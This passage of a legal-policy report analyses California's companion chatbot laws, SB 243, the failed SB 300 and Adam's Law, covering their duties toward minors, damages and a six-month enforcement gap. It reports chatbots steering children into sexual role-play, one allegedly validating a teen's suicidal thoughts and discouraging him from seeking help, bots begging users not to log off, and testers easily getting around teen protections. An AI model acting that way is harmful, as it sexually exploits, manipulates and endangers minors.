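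Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded*, based on tests with Stanford Brainstorm, a mental health lab, also reported harmful sexual interactions and found that testers easily got around Character.AI's protections for teenagers. The attorneys general's letter has 42 signatures but adds little independent evidence. It describes its examples as conversations "that parents have publicly reported", but most of the footnotes lead back to the ParentsTogether Action test, in which adults played the children. The letter independently states that many of the attorneys general's offices have received similar complaints, but it doesn't give a number.

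Company policy, as well as faulty filtering, can expose minors to sexual content. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". In *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI*, his office's press release on an earlier joint letter, Tennessee Attorney General Jonathan Skrmetti distinguished an algorithm that goes wrong, which a company can fix, from guidelines that "affirmatively authorize grooming".

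Section 22602(c)(3) fits these harms poorly. It applies most clearly to explicit images, but the exchanges that ParentsTogether Action describes were conversations. The rule on urging comes closest to applying in two of them. In one, a chatbot playing an adult stepsister suggested a sexual livestream to a 14-year-old and invited him to take part. In the other, a chatbot playing a 21-year-old tried to convince a 12-year-old that she was ready for a sexual encounter. A court could find a direct statement in either, or could decide that a suggestion and a reassurance fall short of telling children what they "should" do. The undressing and the simulated acts raise the same dispute as the written role-play above. The clause does not cover flattery, secrecy or declarations of love, and it would not cover a policy like the one Reuters attributed to Meta, as far as that policy allowed only romantic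 talk.

The rule on images is still useful. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) notes that some companion apps send pictures and video as well as text. A test of text conversations would not detect that risk.

### SB 300's attempt to close the gap

On January 5, 2026, days after the clause took effect, Padilla tried to fix it by replacing the contents of SB 300, an unrelated bill on conflicts of interest, with amendments to section 22602. The amendments deleted "institute reasonable measures to", so that the operator would have to prevent the prohibited output. They also removed "visual" and added "facilitating the exchange of", so that the first rule would cover producing or facilitating the exchange of any "material of sexually explicit conduct".

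| Output to a known minor | SB 243 | SB 300 as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit image | Operator must take reasonable measures | Operator must prevent it |
| Direct urging | Operator must take reasonable measures | Operator must prevent it |
| Written sexual role-play without urging | Probably outside the clause | Operator must probably prevent it |
| Romantic conversation | Outside the clause | Outside the clause |

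The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, which had reportedly dropped its support for SB 243 after the September amendments, supported SB 300. In a letter that the Assembly committee printed, the pediatricians argued that exposure to sexual content in childhood is associated with developmental, emotional and behavioral problems. They added that adolescents are especially open to social influence and may treat a chatbot as a trusted confidant. They wrote that as chatbots become more personal, the law should stop them from facilitating sexual exchanges with minors as well as from generating explicit content. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy argued that operators should have to "actually prevent" minors' exposure to sexual content.

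TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association replied that nobody had yet seen SB 243 work in practice and that the proposal filled no clear gap. Their main objection was that, because injured users can sue, a duty to "prevent" would create "a de facto strict liability regime", meaning liability without fault. Under that standard, one bad output could make an operator liable no matter what safeguards it had built.

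The committee's staff agreed that without "reasonable measures", operators would be liable for sexually explicit content "regardless of the measures they take". But they drew the opposite lesson, writing that if companies really faced that much liability, this "raises significant questions about the safety of these products for minors." The Assembly Appropriations Committee, whose analysis appears in CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026), read the bill the same way and expected more lawsuits.

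The industry's weakest claim is that there was no gap. The word "visual" leaves written role-play largely untouched, which is clear without years of enforcement. Its objection to strict liability is stronger. An operator that cannot guarantee a perfect record may shut minors out altogether, and Governor Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 partly because he feared it would lead to such a ban. Strict liability would also have made the borrowed definition more of a problem. Congress wrote it for pictures, and it is unclear when a written answer about contraception or sexual assault becomes "material of sexually explicit conduct". An operator liable for every mistake would have reason to block those answers too. But the legislature could have made only one of the bill's two main changes, extending the clause to text while keeping "reasonable measures". That would probably have covered the simulated sexual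 acts in the ParentsTogether Action test, though not the flirting or the secrecy, at much less risk to careful companies.

SB 300's supporters and the committees also disagreed about what would trigger its duties. The pediatricians praised the bill for "establishing a constructive knowledge standard", but the Assembly committee analysis that quoted them described the standard as actual knowledge. GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) reproduces the bill's last version, in which the Legislative Counsel's Digest (the official summary) refers to "constructive knowledge" but the operative clause requires "actual knowledge".

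The pediatricians praised a constructive knowledge standard, but the operative clause, which would have been the law, required actual knowledge. They may have relied on the digest, which said "constructive." This mismatch is another possible explanation for the Senate Judiciary Committee's odd description of the new wording as an expansion, since a change to constructive knowledge would have been one. It is unclear whether the drafters meant to write "constructive" in the clause or "actual" in the digest, and no later amendment corrected either.

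The Senate passed SB 300 38 to 0 on January 26, the Assembly privacy committee approved it 12 to 1 on July 1, and the Appropriations Committee approved it 13 to 0 on August 13. On August 30, Assembly Member Cecilia Aguiar-Curry had it moved to the inactive file, where bills wait without a vote. The full Assembly never voted on it, and it died when the two-year session ended. CalMatters' record gives no reason, but the bill was probably redundant because Adam's Law, which Padilla was also carrying, deleted the clause that SB 300 would have rewritten.

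## Enforcement and replacement by Adam's Law

SB 243 leaves enforcement mostly to the people it protects. Section 22605 creates a private right of action, so anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for an injunction, damages, and reasonable attorney's fees and costs. The damages are the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, according to the California Legislature's July 2026 committee analysis of the bill that became Adam's Law.

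"Injury in fact" is a legal term for a real, personal harm rather than a mere breach of the rules. California's Unfair Competition Law uses the same phrase but also requires private plaintiffs to show that they lost money or property. SB 243 does not, so lost sleep or distress might be enough. Plaintiffs must still show that the violation caused the injury, which is difficult when the violation is a missed break reminder. No published trial shows that these reminders work, and an operator could argue that the teenager would have dismissed the reminder and kept chatting.

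### What 20 missed reminders could cost

Suppose the 15-year-old from the earlier examples chats for seven hours without a pause on each of ten Saturdays, and the operator knows he is a minor. The operator owes him two reminders each Saturday and sends none, so it misses 20. If each missed reminder counts as a violation and he can prove an injury, the minimum is 20 × $1,000, or $20,000. He would receive that amount if his actual damages, such as the cost of therapy, were $5,000, but he would receive $50,000 if they were $50,000.

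The assumption about counting matters because the statute does not define a single violation. An operator would argue that it made one mistake, failing to build a timer, and that the minimum is $1,000. The text better supports the boy, because it requires the operator to notify him "at least every three hours", so each three-hour period without a notice is a new failure.

If each missed reminder counts as a separate $1,000 violation, 10,000 teenagers suing together over 20 missed reminders each could claim $200 million, though they would still have to show that they were injured. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the right to sue has drawn attention because of how large damage claims could be.

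### Lawsuits and legal challenges

No lawsuit or ruling under SB 243 seems to have become public by early December 2026. The best-known cases concern deaths before the law took effect. In the Setzer case, a Florida judge rejected Character.AI's First Amendment defense and let the claim proceed under product liability law. The case later settled. Another suit concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. It alleges that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts over several months and discouraged him from seeking help from his family.

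State attorneys general have relied on other laws. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first that a state has brought over chatbot harm. Florida sued OpenAI later that year for deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to the ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) describes a case about deceptive safety claims and danger to the public, and doesn't mention SB 243. General laws are more useful to prosecutors because they cover conduct from before 2026 and harms that SB 243 leaves out.

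Nobody appears to have challenged the constitutionality of SB 243 or Adam's Law in court either. The closest case is over a California law that will require mental health warnings on social media. NetChoice, a technology trade group, argues that the law forces companies to "act as a mouthpiece" for the government, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. A victory for NetChoice would help anyone who wanted to challenge SB 243's suitability warning, which EFF opposed on similar grounds.

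Adam's Law also restricts what chatbots may say to children, which raises the question of whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The July committee analysis cites a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI system's output becomes less connected to a human's choices. The committee's staff concluded that the state may restrict an AI "operating on its own" but admitted that courts are only beginning to consider the issue. The Florida ruling did not settle it for other states.

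The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in September 2025 into the effects of chatbots on children, and a bill to ban AI companions for minors reached the U.S. Senate in October. A proposed moratorium on state AI laws threatens California's rules more directly. According to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, 36 attorneys general wrote to Congress in November 2025 to oppose a moratorium. No moratorium that would displace SB 243 seems to have become law.

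### What companies changed for minors

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that parents would be able to link their accounts to their teenagers', turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if the system detected acute distress. The announcement followed the lawsuit over Raine's death and came nine days before the legislature passed SB 243. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said later that month that he was "encouraged" by the company's actions, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

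Two other companies acted soon after Newsom signed the bill on October 13. Meta announced parental controls on October 17, including summaries of teenagers' chats, limits on which chatbots they could use, and daily time limits. Character.AI's plan to bar users under 18 was reported on October 29. The company also introduced age verification, crisis resources and screen-time notifications.

The committee's staff attribute the companies' changes to lawsuits and growing concern about harm to children, and they link Character.AI's ban to several suits, including Setzer's. They do not credit SB 243. The law may have added some pressure on Meta and Character.AI, but it requires no parental controls, age verification or ban on minors. Lawsuits over children's deaths explain such large changes more convincingly than a duty to send break reminders does.

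### From a veto to Adam's Law

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that were "foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behavior, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexually explicit interactions. Newsom called such interactions abhorrent but feared that the bill could lead to "a total ban on the use of these products by minors". He promised to work with the legislature on another bill in 2026.

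His concern was reasonable, because a strict court might have found nearly every general assistant "foreseeably capable" of a prohibited response. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, instead blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by the industry and promised to return with a stronger bill.

Common Sense Media then joined OpenAI in proposing a ballot measure early in 2026. It would have let voters adopt rules on age assurance, risk assessments, content, privacy and audits. Child safety advocates and civil society groups objected to the measure and to how it had been developed. Children Now, an advocacy group, complained of "numerous loopholes" and serious limits on enforcement. An open letter of March 18 urged people to oppose OpenAI "writing its own regulations". Common Sense Media and OpenAI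 halted the effort, and both supporters and opponents of the later bill told the committee they preferred the normal legislative process.

That bill was SB 1119, by Padilla, Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. Its supporters included Common Sense Media, Children Now, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Los Angeles Unified School District. Some groups wanted it to go further, including a teachers' union that asked for a clear ban on programming chatbots to simulate intimacy, affection or friendship with children.

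Industry groups accepted the general aim but opposed the details. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), an April letter on behalf of five business groups, argued that children differ too much for anyone to predict what would cause a "reasonable child" severe emotional harm. It also warned that independent audits would be expensive and that qualified auditors were scarce. The groups asked legislators to learn from SB 243 before adding to it, but wrongly stated that SB 243 would not take effect until July 2027, when only its annual reporting starts.

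TechNet made a stronger objection to the time limits. SB 1119 uses SB 243's broad definition of a companion chatbot, so a 17-year-old doing schoolwork with a general assistant could reach a time limit meant for chatbots that act as romantic partners. The final law lets parents, but not teenagers, adjust the limits, so a student whose parents never link an account cannot get more time.

Each side won some changes. The final text has rules against simulating romantic interest and encouraging emotional reliance that the version the committee reviewed in July lacked. The industry had attacked that version's ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies as too subjective, and the legislature replaced it with a rule against excessive praise or flattery, which is hardly easier to measure. The legislature also made audits less frequent, and successive summaries on CalMatters show that it dropped punitive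 damages and a general duty to avoid unreasonable risks to minors.

The Senate approved the final bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4. *A Victory for Children*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, quotes Raine's parents calling the bill "a serious and much needed step forward." Newsom signed it on September 10, along with 12 other bills on children's online safety, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026).

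### How the old and new duties compare

The table compares SB 243's treatment of known minors with the final text of Adam's Law, as it appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| Subject | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Age | No duty to determine it | Determine every user's age, or apply the protections for children to everyone |
| AI notice | One disclosure, then a reminder at least every three hours | Notice in child-appropriate language, repeated "periodically" during extended use |
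| Breaks and time limits | Reminder to take a break every three hours | Usage reminders, plus default limits of one hour per session and two hours per day |
| Sexual content | Reasonable measures against explicit images and direct urging | Reasonable measures against obscene matter and sexual abuse material |
| Romantic content | No rule | Reasonable measures against expressing or simulating romantic interest |
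| Parental controls | None | Parents can adjust the defaults and can block access for children under 16 |
| Independent audits | None | First audit by January 1, 2029, or before a later launch, then every two years |
| Civil penalties | None | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 if intentional |
| Private suits | Greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation | Actual damages only |

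Under SB 243, the boy who chats for seven hours on a Saturday receives two reminders and can ignore both. Adam's Law requires the operator to limit him by default to one hour per session and two hours that day. The law doesn't specify how long a pause must last before a new session begins, but the daily limit makes that omission less important. That limit covers only chatbots the same operator controls, however, so he could switch to a competitor's app when his time runs out.

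Operators must also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default, with some flexibility on memory for users aged 16 and 17. They must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, claiming to be human or conscious, or telling a child to hide that they use it. These rules cover several tactics that SB 243 does not, including begging users not to log off.

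The rules on sexual content are harder to compare. Obscenity can include written material, so Adam's Law may reach sexual role-play that SB 243's rule on "visual material" misses. But the legal test for obscenity is demanding and depends partly on whether a work is patently offensive and lacks serious value, so an explicit picture of two adults could fall within SB 243's rule without being legally obscene. The new rule on romantic interest should cover most sexual role-play between a chatbot and a child, but not necessarily a picture sent without any show of affection.

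An operator can largely avoid these duties by excluding minors. Eichen and Leong explain that it must then determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. Apps will mostly use the device's age signal, while websites must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's proposed regulations under that law would permit facial age estimation and identity documents but reject a user's own statement of age. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because he feared it could lead to a ban on minors, and some companies may still find a ban cheaper than building everything that Adam's Law requires. Character.AI announced such a ban before Adam's Law existed.

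Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue the previous year do not need an audit until 2032, and this group probably includes most small companion apps. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit.

### Where private suits become harder

A child can sue under Adam's Law only after suffering "actual harm". Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress. In California, serious emotional distress generally means distress that an ordinary, reasonable person could not cope with. The law sets no minimum payment per violation.

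In the earlier example of the operator that misses 20 notices, the boy's family might be able to prove only $900 in financial harm. Using the same count as before, SB 243 would entitle him to $20,000, while Adam's Law would give him nothing for the financial harm. If the family could prove $5,000 in losses, he would still get $20,000 under SB 243 but only $5,000 under Adam's Law.

A public prosecutor could seek much more. At $5,000 per negligent violation, 20 missed notices could cost the operator $100,000 if a court counted them separately. None of that money would go to the boy, and his family would depend on a prosecutor choosing to take the case, which is less likely for one teenager than for a pattern of violations affecting thousands.

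Families with serious injuries may be better off under Adam's Law, because they can sue over more kinds of conduct, including romantic manipulation and failure to enforce the time limits. They can also sue if an operator fails to take reasonable measures against advertising in a child's chats that breaks the law's rules. But they cannot bring their own claims under Adam's Law over an operator's failure to determine users' ages or conduct an audit, or over its sale of a child's personal information.

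### The apparent six-month gap

The chaptered text of Adam's Law (the version that became law) removes section 22602(c), which contains SB 243's three duties to known minors, without setting a delayed date. California laws without a special date normally take effect on January 1 of the following year, so these duties appear to end on January 1, 2027. The new notices, time limits, content rules and parental controls in Adam's Law become operative on July 1, 2027.

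| Duty | Until December 31, 2026 | January 1 to June 30, 2027 | From July 1, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243's three duties to known minors | In force | Deleted | Deleted |
| Adam's Law: age determination | Not in force | In force | In force |
| Adam's Law: notices, time limits, content rules and parental controls | Not in force | Not in force | In force |
| SB 243's general AI notice, suicide protocol and suitability warning | In force | In force | In force |

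For 181 days, then, operators may know much more about which users are minors but owe those users fewer specific protections. An operator that chooses not to determine ages must instead give all users the protections in sections 21812(d) and 21813, but those sections are not operative until July, so this alternative doesn't clearly help. A plaintiff could argue that the choice brings the protections into force early for that operator, but the explicit July date makes this argument difficult.

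The gap appears to be an unintended result of late amendments. The version that the Assembly committee reviewed in July left SB 243's duties in place, so starting the new duties in July 2027 would have left no gap. TechNet complained that operators would face two sets of reminders and two legal tests for sexual content, and the committee's staff suggested aligning the laws. Amendments in August deleted the old duties but kept the July 2027 start date for most of the new ones.

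By early December, no one seems to have published commentary on the gap or introduced a bill to close it. Eichen and Leong give both dates, January 1 for the law and July 1 for most of its new obligations. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, which is too late. The legislature would need an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Adam's Law passed with much more than two-thirds.

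Many teenagers may notice little difference in the meantime. New York still requires companion platforms to give all users reminders every three hours, and a company that has built one reminder system for the whole country has little reason to switch it off in California. Companies that adopted measures against explicit images for their own reasons are also likely to keep them. But a family whose child receives such an image in March 2027 would have to rely on laws other than section 22602(c).

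Claims about conduct in 2026 may also be at risk. Under a long-standing rule, California courts often end a claim that rests entirely on a statute if the legislature repeals that statute before final judgment, unless the repeal includes a clause preserving existing claims. SB 1119 has no such clause for section 22602(c). A plaintiff would argue that section 22605, which creates the right to sue, remains in force, but a family with a claim over missed reminders still has good reason to sue promptly.

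People will still be able to sue under Section 22605 over the parts of SB 243 that survive, with the same $1,000 minimum. A teenager misled into believing a chatbot is human could still sue under the general AI notice rule, and an operator without a suicide protocol would still be liable to anyone injured as a result. The requirements for a suitability warning and an annual report to the Office of Suicide Prevention also survive.
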